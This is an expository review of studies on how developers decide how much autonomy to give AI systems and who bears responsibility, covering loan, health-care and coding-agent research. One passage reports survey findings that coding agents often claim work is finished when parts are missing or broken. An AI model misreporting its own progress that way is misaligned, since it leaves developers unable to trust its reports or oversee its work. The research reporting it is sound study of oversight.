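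Several participants recommended limits and also suggested features that might enforce them. Some wanted the system to explain to users that a score should not be the only basis for a decision. P1 in Barbosa's study proposed a screen on which users would confirm that they were not using the system in a forbidden context, but then considered that a user might lie. P2 held back from adding more safeguards because he worried about paternalism. P8 couldn't think of anything that would prevent undesirable consequences.

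The notice and the confirmation screen are weak limits on autonomy, because a loan officer can click through both and follow every recommendation, and neither requires anyone to review the application again. P4 in Barbosa's study proposed something closer to human validation, writing that the system should accept suggestions from a human reviewer to correct certain mistakes.

Participants said that writing to "you" reminded them of the people on the other side. P1 said it created a bit more empathy. P2 said that developers usually focus on optimizing some value and don't worry about people, and he felt this form made him think about ethics more than the Model Card did. P5 found the wording unfamiliar because he mostly wrote in the third person, which supports the idea that the impersonal style of the Model Cards was partly habit.

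These reports of empathy are weak evidence that the form changed anyone's attitude. If participants hadn't mentioned the "I" and "you" wording by the end of the second call, the interviewer could ask about it. Barbosa had helped invent the form, knew the participants and coded their answers, and he acknowledges that he may have noticed what he expected to find. Nunes and colleagues also say that the results for the two forms cannot be compared directly.

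### Prudence or shared responsibility

Participants said they wanted another person to validate the output. Nunes and colleagues think participants recognized how little they knew about how the system might behave and tried to share responsibility for its results, although they had made crucial design decisions themselves. If a bank employee approves every loan, the employee appears to be responsible for a bad one, even if the developer's choice of data caused it.

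P2 may also have recommended against automating credit analysis out of ordinary caution. His written reason was that the model might behave in unexpected ways. He had no trained model or test results, so promising that the system could run alone would have been reckless. An engineer who fully accepted responsibility for the loan model would probably have written the same thing.

The sessions with the other form give stronger evidence for the team's interpretation. Two of Barbosa's participants wrote in the first person but still passed responsibility to the client. P8 compared the algorithm to a tool and said that "the person that uses the tool is responsible for the consequences". P4 said of the bank's staff that if there was a problem, "it is their problem".

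P4 also said during the same exercise that mishandling sensitive information could harm the user. Barbosa found that participants mostly accepted responsibility for what they did during development but assigned more of it to others when they talked about how people would use the system later. That division is partly reasonable, since a developer can't stop a bank from ignoring a clear warning. It is less reasonable when the developer noticed a flaw and never wrote it down, because the bank then can't correct for it.

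The two motives would lead to different designs. A developer who mainly wants someone else to take the blame needs only a reviewer's signature, while one worried about errors has a reason to ask how many cases the reviewer will see, what information comes with each score and how often the reviewer overrules the model. None of the participants' remarks in the article go into this detail. Their silence doesn't show that they were trying to avoid blame, because the exercise was short and imaginary and neither form has a question about the reviewer's working conditions.

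Nunes and colleagues also connect these validators with the "someone" whom the ballot developers expected to deal with the public. The comparison is loose, because a bank employee who makes the final decision can prevent a wrongful refusal, unlike a colleague who only explains the system.

### Why these developers sounded warier

The abstract of the 2022 version, *Using model cards for ethical reflection*, presents participants' reluctance to grant full autonomy as a contrast with previous studies. The 2024 article limits the contrast to the trust that the ballot developers expressed at first. Nunes and colleagues find their participants' views similar to what those developers said after the interviewer asked about social consequences.

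They propose two possible explanations. The form and the opening questions may have drawn participants' attention to risks, or the participants may have been more alert to them to begin with. The ballot developers worked in a private research centre, and only one of them mentioned algorithmic bias or a related issue as a topic of study. The eight graduate students belonged to a department whose courses touch on the ethics of computing, and at least half were already interested in it.

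There is good evidence that prompts affected what participants talked about. The Model Card's sections on Ethical Considerations and on Caveats and Recommendations account for 77 of the 142 coded passages. Participants had also heard questions about unethical software, read the principles and been told in the brief that the form would cover potential ethical problems. Half had completed the other form, which had 19 questions, at least a day before they saw the Model Card.

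The principle of autonomy may have led some participants directly to human validation. Barbosa uses P4's proposal for a human reviewer to illustrate how participants started from a principle and then looked for a matching problem. Nunes and colleagues make a similar link in their analysis of the Model Cards, where they assume that restricting the system preserves the autonomy of the people involved. Restricting it does let the loan officer keep the power to decide, but it does little for the applicant, who may have no more say over an officer's refusal than over a machine's.

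It is less clear whether the prompts also changed anyone's mind. P8, a participant in Barbosa's study, said the questions in the Extended Metacommunication Template "promoted discussion, but did not really change my mind." This is one person's account of one form, but it is more direct evidence than the passage counts. Every participant saw the ethical principles, and nobody measured their trust before and after the session.

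The contrast could also come from the different tasks in the two studies rather than from different attitudes. The ballot developers had each trained a model on a familiar dataset and had accuracy figures to point to. The graduate students had only an imaginary model, so they had no results to be confident about. Any confidence they did express in their metrics might be missing from the findings, because the coders set aside most material without ethical content.

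There is usually a right answer when reading a handwritten digit, but people can disagree about who deserves a university place. Nunes and colleagues also deliberately chose scenarios that could greatly affect someone's life, taken from examples in Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, two books about the harm that automated decisions can do. A developer could therefore want a person to decide on loans but let software read digits without being inconsistent.

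The researchers and participants were graduate students in the same department, and some had taken courses or worked on projects together, which may also have affected the answers. A participant who knows that a colleague studies responsible AI may hesitate to tell him that the bank should automate everything. The coders had also conducted the interviews, so they could probably recognize people in the anonymized transcripts, and they admit they may have felt pressure to produce interesting findings.

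## Developers in health care and other high-stakes fields

The graduate students who wanted a person to approve each loan were designing for imaginary borrowers. Errors in the tools that health care developers build for hospitals and insurers can deprive a patient of treatment. Interviews with these developers show whether they also want a person to decide, and whom they hold responsible for mistakes.

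### Forty interviews in health care

Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 40 people developing predictive tools at 15 US organisations. The tools estimated, for example, which patients would develop a disease, return to hospital or cost a lot to treat. The team published two papers on the same interviews, so neither independently confirms the other. *Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) examines how participants talked about responsibility. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (2023) covers the harms participants named and what they thought caused them.

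The team recruited between July 2019 and July 2020, mostly through LinkedIn, and 40 of the 76 people it contacted agreed to take part. Most (29) worked for companies that make health-care software, and 16 were senior managers. Fourteen had an advanced degree in a health-related subject, including four with medical degrees. Unlike the students, all 40 participants worked for organisations that were developing such tools.

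Participants named harms to patients, to social groups and to the health system. For patients, they worried about privacy and about tools that steer care away from people who need it or towards people who don't. P2 and P24 pointed out that patients might go untreated if a model wrongly rates them as low risk. P6 mentioned a well-known study of a widely used tool that had directed resources away from African American patients. P17 was concerned about models that optimize for cost. If one group receives less care than another for the same illness, less is spent on its members, and such a model may rate them as healthier.

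The harms to the health system included money wasted on useless tools, doctors losing skills, and alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts because there are too many. The last two weaken oversight by making clinicians worse at catching a tool's errors.

Participants also described why developers themselves can miss errors. Health records come in several formats and are stored in separate systems. P42 said developers may not realize they have "overfitted a model to a big pile of garbage", meaning the model has learned the quirks of bad data. P18 said the scariest kind of model is one that predicts well without anyone knowing why.

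### The clinician who decides

Some participants saw the clinician as the safeguard against harm to individual patients. P9 said that the tool "totally leaves it in the clinician's hands" and compared it to a cartoon dog that turns into an arrow to show people where to look. The clinician then examines the patient and decides on treatment. P14 thought clinicians were responsible for understanding the details of an algorithm so they could apply its results properly.

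P9 was describing decision support, which protects the patients a tool flags better than those it doesn't. Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate, and flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Clinicians who examine everyone on the list can dismiss the 60 false alarms. P2 and P24 had in mind the harm to patients like the ten the tool missed. Those ten are not on the list, so the clinicians' final say protects them only if somebody notices them another way.

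P14's expectation is also hard to reconcile with P18's fear. If developers can't explain why a model predicts well, clinicians are unlikely to work it out in the little time they have. They could still learn which patients the model tends to make wrong predictions about, but only if the developers have tested for this and shared the results.

P24 recognised that developers make some decisions before anyone sees a case. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are at risk, and recall is the share of at-risk patients the tool flags. In the example above, precision is 40% and recall is 80%. A developer can usually raise one by lowering the other. P24 said that the people commissioning a system often don't understand these measures, which gives a data scientist "tremendous powers" over where to set the threshold. For a system handling insurance claims, P24 would rather adjust it towards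 paying claims than denying them. A claims officer might review cases later, but the developer would already have chosen which kind of error the system would make more often.

Nichol and colleagues classify P9's remark as a way of minimizing the developer's responsibility. This is debatable, because P9 may have been describing how the product works, and in many hospitals a doctor does decide on treatment. The remark would be an evasion if P9 used it as a reason not to look for errors that clinicians can't catch. But P9 also talked about working with clinical colleagues to see how the tool interacts with the clinician, which suggests that P9 still cared about what happens after the tool makes a prediction.

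### Who accepted responsibility

Nichol and colleagues grouped P9's argument with seven others under moral disengagement, an idea the psychologist Albert Bandura developed to explain how people can act unethically without blaming themselves. They claim only that the remarks resembled this mental process, not that it was at work in their participants.

| What the remark played down | Argument | Example |
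|---|---|---|
| Risk | Health care is no different from other fields | P20 thought identity theft could do more damage than most leaked diagnoses |
| Risk | Current practice is worse | P16 found decisions based on gut feeling scarier than a computer's |
| Risk | The benefits justify the risks | P15 knew of terrible uses but wanted machine learning to help medicine |
| Risk | The problem lies in other kinds of AI | P10 saw little risk in clinical decision support |
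| Responsibility | The clinician decides | P9 left treatment in the clinician's hands |
| Responsibility | Misuse is the problem | P31 said that harm depended on users' motives |
| Responsibility | It isn't my job | P17 was not a health economist and had not tried to optimize for such matters |
| Responsibility | Regulation prevents harm | P26's company took comfort from federal law |

Some of these arguments may be correct. A hospital can test, for instance, whether a doctor's judgment is worse than a model's prediction. It is fair to call P16's opinion disengagement only if P16 offered it as a reason to ignore the model's own faults.

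Other participants readily accepted responsibility. P8 said that if a tool wrongly flagged someone who then went through a distressing treatment, developers would be at least partly to blame. P5's team had steered colleagues away from building models that predicted cost.

Nichol and colleagues found almost no overlap between the participants who distanced themselves from harm and those who showed moral engagement. But the quotations in *Not in my AI* don't divide developers neatly into two types, so the paper's eight categories are more useful for sorting remarks than for sorting people. Of the 14 people quoted, P20 and P26 appear on both sides. P26 relied on federal law in one case, but also said they probably wouldn't work for their company unless they thought members of its clients' health plans would benefit. P16, who found human judgment scarier, belonged to a team that was willing to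 sacrifice some performance to make its work transparent, so that outsiders could check it.

It is also unclear how directly the interviewers raised the subject. According to the abstract of *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, the team asked developers about their role in reducing harm. In the earlier paper, the researchers say they didn't ask about responsibility directly, and the topics they list for the interview guide fit that account better. If they didn't ask directly, a participant who mentioned only the clinician may have accepted a share of responsibility without saying so. The team did not design the study to measure how common each view was. It also found no characteristic of the participants or their employers that predicted who understood the problems best, though the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

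Developers who accepted responsibility didn't necessarily act on it. Few of those who recognised a moral problem described doing anything about it, and Nichol and colleagues suggest that they may have lacked the knowledge or power to act. One developer (P1) wondered how to keep genomic data away from insurance underwriters. Another (P20) disliked some possible uses of the company's products but expected companies to do what they wanted. Having a clinician check each prediction would not solve either problem, because an insurer could misuse the data even if every prediction were correct.

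### Developers and the people affected

The health-care developers talked about patients, but the team didn't interview any patients. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed both AI practitioners and decision subjects, seven of each, for about 50 minutes per person. The practitioners came from seven companies, and their fields included medicine, law and finance. Two worked in research and development, and the other five were executives or research managers. Five of the decision subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services.

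The researchers recruited some participants from among friends and colleagues. Four of the seven decision subjects had a background in computing or engineering, so they may have understood automated decisions better than most applicants. None of the seven had been subject to decisions by a system that the practitioners in the study had built.

Both groups said that to trust an AI, a person must expect it to help and have something at stake, which matches Lee and See's definition. For most people the stakes were health or money, but the loan applicant also recalled feeling vulnerable when a dating app's recommendations seemed to imply that they were ugly. Four practitioners and one decision subject added that the task must be complex. If you can easily check an answer, you don't need to trust whoever gave it. This complicates human validation, because reviewers most need to trust a system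 when they are least able to check it.

Some practitioners distinguished trust from reliance. The head of a company whose system evaluates law cases said users might follow a recommendation because they had no alternative. Another practitioner was willing to assume trust was intact as long as people used the system and there weren't too many complaints. That test would miss rejected applicants who don't know a model was involved. One job applicant wanted employers at least to disclose that they use such a system, so that applicants don't lose their chance because they don't know how it works.

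The groups differed most clearly about human involvement on the question of how people should be able to interact with a system. Practitioners wanted users to be able to explore a recommendation, for example by asking for more explanation, while decision subjects wanted to influence the decisions made about them. The loan applicant wanted to negotiate with the AI and point out things it had overlooked, and others felt "filtered out" or treated as statistics.

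Letting a loan officer question and overrule a model would give practitioners much of what they asked for. But the applicant might still have no way to tell the officer that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake. To give the people subject to these decisions what they wanted, the bank would have to let applicants add information or contest the result.

One decision subject, a computer engineer who had applied for a job, said, "I don't trust mixing humans and machines." This participant thought that either a person or a machine should make the whole decision, because otherwise nobody knows what role the person plays or whose judgment takes priority. The participant also doubted the value of explanations, arguing that anyone with enough time to review them would have made the decision without AI.

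A company could answer the first objection by defining when the person may overrule the system and telling applicants. The second is harder, because checking a recommendation saves no time if it takes as long as deciding from scratch, and a much faster check may miss what the applicant most needs someone to notice. This was only one person's view, but it challenges the assumption that adding a person makes a decision more acceptable to the people affected, which the loan and admissions developers hardly discussed.

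Some practitioners stressed the importance of telling clients how they had prepared the data and built the system, but no decision subject connected this with trust. One practitioner wanted to educate the public about AI in general, but two decision subjects saw little point in educational events. The loan applicant's reason was that often nobody knows how a particular system really works.

Part of the contrast may come from the interview questions. Both groups were asked the same questions about what trust means, and they defined it similarly. But to learn what influences trust, the interviewers asked practitioners how they tried to establish it and asked decision subjects about their own experiences. People describing a strategy for clients will sound different from people describing a rejection. Vereschak and colleagues also focused on the disagreements, although both groups agreed that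 performance and errors matter.

The researchers cite a study by Jakesch and colleagues, which found that people working on AI considered responsible-AI values less important, on average, than the general public did. They also cite Ramesh and colleagues, who found that people subject to financial decisions made with AI sometimes trusted it too much because they saw it as a higher authority. The people affected by these decisions are therefore not always warier than developers, and a borrower who trusts a lender's software may not think to ask for a person.

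### An experiment with meals and prison sentences

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) tested whether higher stakes change trust by varying the stakes in a study of 320 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants were not developers, so the results can only suggest what developers might think.

Each participant read about two decisions, in random order. In one, a customer of a meal service needed a meal plan, and in the other, a court had to decide the length of a prison sentence. Ashoori and Weisz randomly varied six other factors:

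- whether the AI decided alone or a person decided with its help
- whether data scientists or automated software had built the model
- whether people could see why the model reached its result
- whether information about its training and testing was available
- whether information about decisions for other people was available
- whether information about the model's confidence was available

Together with the stakes, these factors produced 128 versions, each of which received five ratings. The researchers had recruited 362 people but discarded the work of 42 who answered fewer than three of four attention questions correctly. Participants rated several statements about each process from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), with these average results:

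| Rating | Meal plan | Prison sentence | Person decides with AI | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Reliability | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Technical competence | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Personal attachment (liking the process) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Higher stakes lowered every rating except reliability, which in this study meant giving consistent results. Participants evidently expected the AI to be as consistent in sentencing as in planning meals, but they trusted the sentencing process less. The developer in the ballot study who demanded near-perfect accuracy for an election similarly distinguished what a model can do from what the situation requires.

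The drop in the technical competence rating was the largest effect of the stakes, but it is harder to interpret because one of the statements in the rating was that using an AI model was appropriate in the scenario. Participants who objected to any use of AI in court would have disagreed with that statement even if they thought the model worked perfectly.

Whether the AI decided alone or a person had the final say mattered much less. Participants rated the two almost equally trustworthy, and the difference was not statistically significant. They liked the process slightly more when a person decided, but rated it slightly more reliable when the AI did. Describing how the developers had trained and tested the model had a larger effect, raising the trustworthiness rating from 2.0 to 2.4.

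Participants' comments suggest that opposite opinions may have cancelled each other out. Some wanted a judge because an AI lacks empathy and can't take special circumstances into account. Others preferred the AI because a judge might be biased or emotional. The average difference can therefore be close to zero even when people care a great deal about who decides.

In one experiment, having a human decider did not consistently improve ratings more for prison sentences than for meal plans, so the results don't show that higher stakes made people want a human to decide. Ashoori and Weisz tested every pair of factors, and only two other pairs consistently had a combined effect. But the experiment had no version in which a person decided without AI. One participant distrusted any system with input into important decisions, even though the judge in that scenario had the final say, and so wanted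 less AI involvement than either version offered.

Unlike meal planning, sentencing also involves punishment, and several participants mentioned racial or other bias in the courts. Because everyone rated both scenarios, the contrast may have led participants to rate sentencing lower than they would have on its own. Comparing the approval of a 500-euro loan with the approval of a mortgage would better isolate the effect of the stakes.

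### Developers who imagine being patients

In the 40 health-care interviews, participant P25 described colleagues asking themselves how they would feel if a model made a prediction about them. Members of the same research group later turned this idea into an exercise with 20 other developers of health-care tools. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026) put these developers into five groups of four and gave each group three design tasks about patients at risk of diabetes.

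The groups first planned a research project and then a tool for a health system. The third task repeated the second, but participants had to imagine that they received their own care from that system. They wrote their ideas on virtual sticky notes, and the researchers kept explicit talk of ethics to a minimum.

Social and ethical issues appeared on 5 of 153 notes in the first task (3%), 10 of 138 in the second (7%) and 23 of 79 in the third (29%). Notes about patients and other stakeholders besides the developers rose from 4% to 16% to 66%. Ten of the 20 participants talked about themselves as patients in the third task, compared with one in the first two. One wondered what their doctor would think of the tool, and another asked what the backup plan was for an automatic diagnosis.

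Some of this change could come from the fixed order of the tasks. By the third task, participants had already written down their technical ideas for the same tool, so other subjects would probably have made up a larger share of the notes anyway. This can't fully explain the change, because the number of notes on social and ethical issues more than doubled while the total fell. But no group repeated the second task without imagining themselves as patients, so the study can't separate the effect of the new perspective from the effect of more time to think. The statistical tests also compare individual notes, although the notes came from only 20 people working in groups.

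One participant objected that being a patient would be a major conflict of interest, since their own priorities could bias the model. This is a good reason not to replace asking patients with the exercise. A developer with a steady income and a technical education may worry about data privacy and forget the cost of a bus to the clinic. Another participant wrote, more usefully, that somebody who differs biologically from most patients has a reason to make the model work for a wider range of people.

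The exercise is better evidence than the ballot interviews that changing perspective can alter what developers pay attention to, because its second and third tasks differed only in perspective. But den Braven and colleagues didn't measure trust, and more notes about patients don't necessarily lead to a different design. An earlier experiment, cited in the study of 40 interviews, found that considering a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on design decisions compared with a control group. Imagining oneself as a patient may work better than reading a code, but nobody has shown this by comparing the two.

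A second recent study partly contradicts the idea that developers pass responsibility to others. Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, held two focus groups in 2024 with 13 people from five US academic institutions. Seven were graduate students or research assistants. Participants felt that too much of the ethical burden fell on developers, who had little training or support for it. They also worried about AI's effect on doctors' autonomy. One participant disagreed with the others and said they tended to focus on accuracy, "not actually the ethics".

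Academic researchers may feel this burden more than company employees because journals and ethics boards question them about it. One participant began to think seriously about ethics only after reviewers raised the subject. People in a focus group also hear one another's answers, which may make it harder to admit indifference. The study is therefore better evidence that some developers feel responsible than that developers in general have changed since the 2019 and 2020 interviews.

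Fantus and colleagues want clinicians and health systems to share in ethical decisions when AI is used in practice. They also cite research showing that clinicians often assume somebody has examined a tool for ethical problems before it reaches them. This creates a gap in oversight if developers like P9 rely on clinicians to catch harmful predictions that the clinicians expect developers to have prevented.

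### What higher stakes change

The developers who compared health care with other industries talked mainly about the consequences of failure. P2 found the work frightening because a patient might die, whereas a mistake in another business might only mean that an "Uber didn't show up". P3 said the technology industry tolerates failure in a way that medicine can't. Like the participants who rated prison sentences, these developers seem to demand more of a system when the stakes are high, but they don't necessarily think it is less accurate.

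It is less clear that high stakes make developers want a human to decide. Clinicians made treatment decisions long before predictive tools existed, so developers who leave those decisions to them may be following custom. The loan developers' request for a bank employee, which went against their brief, is better evidence that developers want a human to decide. But they had no low-stakes system for comparison, and Ashoori and Weisz's participants cared little, on average, whether a person or the AI had the final say.

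Developers in high-stakes fields also differed in how responsible they felt. P24 worried that a badly chosen threshold could deny somebody treatment, while P10, who worked on clinical decision support, saw little risk in it. P10 didn't explain why, but possibly because a clinician decides whether to act on such a tool's output. If developers take less care because they expect a clinician to catch mistakes, human validation will make patients safer only if the clinician corrects more errors than the developers' reduced care lets through.

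## Software developers deciding what AI may do in their own work

The developers of the loan, admissions and health-care tools were deciding how much to leave to somebody else, such as a bank employee or a clinician. Developers who use AI to help them write software have to check its output themselves, which takes time, and colleagues may blame them for a mistake they approved. If they still want a person to decide, they are accepting extra work and possible blame that the loan developers could pass on to the bank.

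### Where Microsoft developers draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, examined how much autonomy 448 professional developers at Microsoft would give AI. The developers answered two open questions about each of the two or three kinds of work they did most: where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The team then went through the answers task by task and recorded the highest level of autonomy each developer would accept. It adapted its scale from one that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995:

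| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| L1: None | Nothing | Decides and does the work |
| L2: Decision support | Makes suggestions | Decides and does the work |
| L3: Consensual | Produces the work | Must approve it before it takes effect |
| L4: Monitored | Decides and acts | May veto |
| L5: Full automation | Decides and acts | Has little or no involvement |

L3 corresponds to the loan refusal that goes out when an officer clicks to approve it, and L4 to the refusal that goes out at five o'clock unless an officer stops it.

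The median response was L3. Of the 1,535 responses, 74% were at L3 or below, 10% at L4 and 16% at L5. These are shares of responses, and the same person can appear at several levels. P276, for example, wanted only suggestions for ambiguous or high-stakes decisions but also appears at L5.

More responses fall at L5 than at L4, which is odd because keeping a veto takes a developer little effort. The way responses were classified may partly explain this. The remark that illustrates P276's L5 rating describes using AI from a first idea "to shipping the product", which is heavy use, but it doesn't mention giving up control. P288, also at L5, wrote that implementation "shouldn't require too much oversight", which still leaves room for some.

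Three language models classified the answers using fixed rules and majority vote. Two researchers re-coded the answers of 67 participants and agreed closely with the models, but people and models applying the same rules can both read too much into a short answer. When an answer fell between two levels, the team counted it at the lower one in these percentages, which biases them in the opposite direction. The split between L4 and L5 is therefore less certain than the finding that most responses stopped short of letting AI decide.

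Developers accepted the least autonomy in what the team calls meta-work: mentoring, communicating with stakeholders, learning, research and documentation. Design and planning had the next lowest level. The median for both categories was L2, meaning that developers typically wanted suggestions but intended to do the work themselves. Many wanted no AI at all in mentoring or sensitive conversations with clients. The exception was documentation, which developers were often happy to let AI write if they could approve the result. In design, they worried about mistakes that are hard to reverse. P10 wrote that "misalignment here can derail entire projects".

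The team compared each category with development work, such as coding and fixing bugs. The odds ratio for accepting more autonomy was 0.33 for meta-work, 0.42 for design and planning, and 1.67 for quality and risk work, which covers testing, code review and security. At these ratios, a developer with a 50% chance of accepting more than a certain level of autonomy in coding would have about a 25% chance for meta-work, 30% for design and planning, and 63% for quality and risk work. Developers may feel safer delegating testing because an AI that writes extra tests can miss a bug without adding a new one.

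The paper almost certainly uses answers from an earlier survey, conducted in July 2025, which *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) had already reported. The counts of emails sent, replies received and replies rejected are identical. The 448 developers would then be the ones among that survey's 860 respondents who wrote usable answers to the open questions. They make up about 6% of the 8,000 developers who received the email, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to write. Coding agents have also improved a great deal since the survey.

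### Accountability and demanding work

The survey also asked developers how they saw each task. Accountability is how responsible they feel for the outcome, identity is how far they identify with the task and enjoy it, and demand is how much mental effort it takes. Choudhuri and colleagues tested whether these ratings predicted two steps up the scale, and did the same for experience with AI and tolerance of risk. Each odds ratio below is for an increase of one standard deviation, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result:

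| Factor | Letting AI produce the work (L2 to L3) | Letting AI decide without required approval (L3 to L4) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.82* | 0.91 |
| Identity | 0.89 | 0.78* |
| Demand | 0.97 | 1.20* |
| AI experience | 1.27 | 1.29* |
| Risk tolerance | 1.40 | 1.46* |

These effects are modest. Feeling one standard deviation more accountable would lower a developer's chance of letting AI produce the work from 50% to about 45%. A similar rise in demand would raise the chance of letting AI decide from 50% to about 55%.

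Accountability seems to matter at the first step, when AI goes from making suggestions to producing the work, because developers then have to answer for errors they didn't make and that may be hard to see. A developer who only takes suggestions still thinks the problem through and writes the solution. P174 didn't want AI to handle any of the work, "given that I am accountable for it", but welcomed its feedback on designs and code.

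At L3, the AI produces the work, but the developer still has to understand it well enough to approve it, which is harder when the task is hard. Moving to L4 removes the effort of approval, which would explain why demand made a difference only at the second step. P56 wrote that there was "simply too much work to do to want to keep doing it myself". However, this remark is about the amount of work, while the survey question was about how much mental effort a task takes. P56 was also explaining why AI should do the coding, not why nobody should check it.

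If the explanation is right, developers are more willing to give up approval on the tasks where errors are probably hardest to spot. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that companies distinguish repetitive work, which they can safely hand over to AI, from difficult work that builds a developer's judgment. A manager who measures only how much work gets done will hand over both when a deadline approaches.

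The team concludes that accountability determines whether developers let AI act, the first step, and that identity and demand determine whether they let it decide, the second. The evidence for this is strongest for demand, which had almost no effect at the first step. Accountability lowered the odds at both steps, and the difference between the two estimates (0.82 and 0.91) could be due to chance. The same is true of identity. Experience with AI and risk tolerance each had nearly the same effect at both steps, although only one of the two results for each is significant.

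Differences between individual developers mattered much more than any of these ratings. The factors the team measured explained about 10% of the variation at the first step and 7% at the second. Adding each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised these figures to 57% and 54%. A developer's job and sense of responsibility therefore only weakly predict how much autonomy that person will accept.

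### The name on the approval

Accountability appears to have the opposite effect in *AI Where It Matters*, the earlier paper on the survey. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were slightly more open to AI support and used it more. The two results fit together if accountable developers want AI to check their work but not to do it for them. Choudhuri and colleagues found that accountability had this effect only among developers who enjoy exploring new technology. They suggest that these developers have learned to use AI to check their work, while others see it as one more thing to check.

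Code review shows why a developer might accept AI's help but keep the decision. Another developer usually reads and approves a change before it joins the shared code, and the approval is recorded under the reviewer's name. P117 couldn't fully delegate the final review because "my approval puts my name on it". In *You Shall Not Pass!*, P120 says almost the same and adds that approving makes the reviewer partly responsible. These reviewers expect to answer for the result themselves, unlike the loan developers who left responsibility to the bank's staff.

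Other developers wanted to limit AI for reasons unrelated to blame. P110 didn't want AI to write code because "that's the part I enjoy". P409 feared that relying on AI would lead to errors that eventually nobody would understand, and P17 had seen AI invent things "with absolute certainty". P165 wanted every change to a live system to stay behind "human gates". A more accurate AI would address P17's objection but not P110's.

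Developers in the survey also chose the five most important of eight principles for AI tools. Most chose reliability and safety (85%) and privacy and security (77%), while only 32% chose fairness. One developer, P43, thought all the principles mattered but picked the basics because tools weren't yet getting those right. The odds of choosing fairness were about three times as high for meta-work as for development. These priorities make sense for people who mostly want code that works, but they might be different for a model that scores loan applicants.

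Reluctance to sign off on a machine's work predates coding agents. For *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 users of tools that automatically choose and train machine-learning models. Six of them had gone back to building models by hand for critical projects. One participant could inspect everything his tool did but still lacked the "hands-on experience" to put his signature on the result.

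### Approving without looking closely

Developers who prefer to approve AI's work may not check it carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents what they do in practice. They collected the answers in August and September 2026 through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Half the respondents used agents daily.

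An agent may stop during a task to ask whether it can run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service. The survey listed seven types of action, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Some of those approvals may be sensible, since a developer who has seen the same harmless command fifty times doesn't need to study it again. But respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a thorough code review may not reveal what a command did, because it can delete data or expose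 a password without leaving a trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that experienced users may watch an agent as it works and interrupt it when something looks wrong, and they cite usage records from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that fit this idea. A user who is watching can stop an agent that has misunderstood its task, but can't react in time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

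Developers who gave agents more autonomy also didn't use more safeguards to compensate. They often approved more of the work without close review, especially in planning, architecture and security. This makes the Microsoft survey less reassuring, because most responses stopped at a level that still requires a developer to approve the work, and that approval protects the software only if the developer actually reviews the work.

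The coding-agent survey also found that autonomy depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2%. The developer also mattered more than the kind of work in the Microsoft survey. Wu and colleagues think that habit and convenience may influence how much autonomy people grant in practice more than the stakes of each task do, and point out that many agents apply one set of permissions to a whole session. A developer who would like to approve every security change but let the agent write documentation freely may find it easier to choose one setting for both. The remaining 70% of the variation could include developers changing the setting from task to task, so the result doesn't mean that each developer has a single fixed level.

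### The burden of supervision

Most respondents (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The activities they most often found demanding were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes across files and sessions (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

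Developers may not be able to rely much on an agent's reports of its own progress. In the survey, 41% of respondents said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken. Developers then have to check work an agent reports as finished as carefully as unfinished work, or risk discovering the problems later.

To save the time a rewrite would cost, half the respondents sometimes approved code that they only partly understood. Nearly as many (46%) feared having to answer for code that they couldn't fully follow or had stopped thinking of as their own. The Microsoft developers gave responsibility as a reason to keep control, but these answers suggest that being responsible for code doesn't guarantee control over it.

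Developers were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't understand if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work or to deal with approval requests and interruptions. The correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22), and the other eight supervision activities showed no significant link. Fatigue may lead developers to approve code they don't understand, but approving it may also make later supervision more tiring. Wu and colleagues leave this question for future research.

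These findings are all self-reported, and people may be embarrassed to admit how little they check. The team kept only 203 of 583 submissions. It removed 251, mainly because people had finished the questionnaire too quickly to have answered with care. The percentages describe this group of agent users and can't show how common these habits are among developers in general.

### Bounded, observable and reversible

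The survey asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. The team coded 175 answers, and 66% of them asked for reliable work. One respondent wanted "making autonomy bounded, observable and reversible", and Wu and colleagues used those three words to group most of the other requests:

| Condition | What developers asked for | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | A view of what the agent does and why, and questions instead of guesses | 35% |
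| Bounded | Permissions, approval points, security safeguards and limits on sensitive data | 34% |
| Reversible | Ways to limit or undo damage, such as saved checkpoints | 19% |

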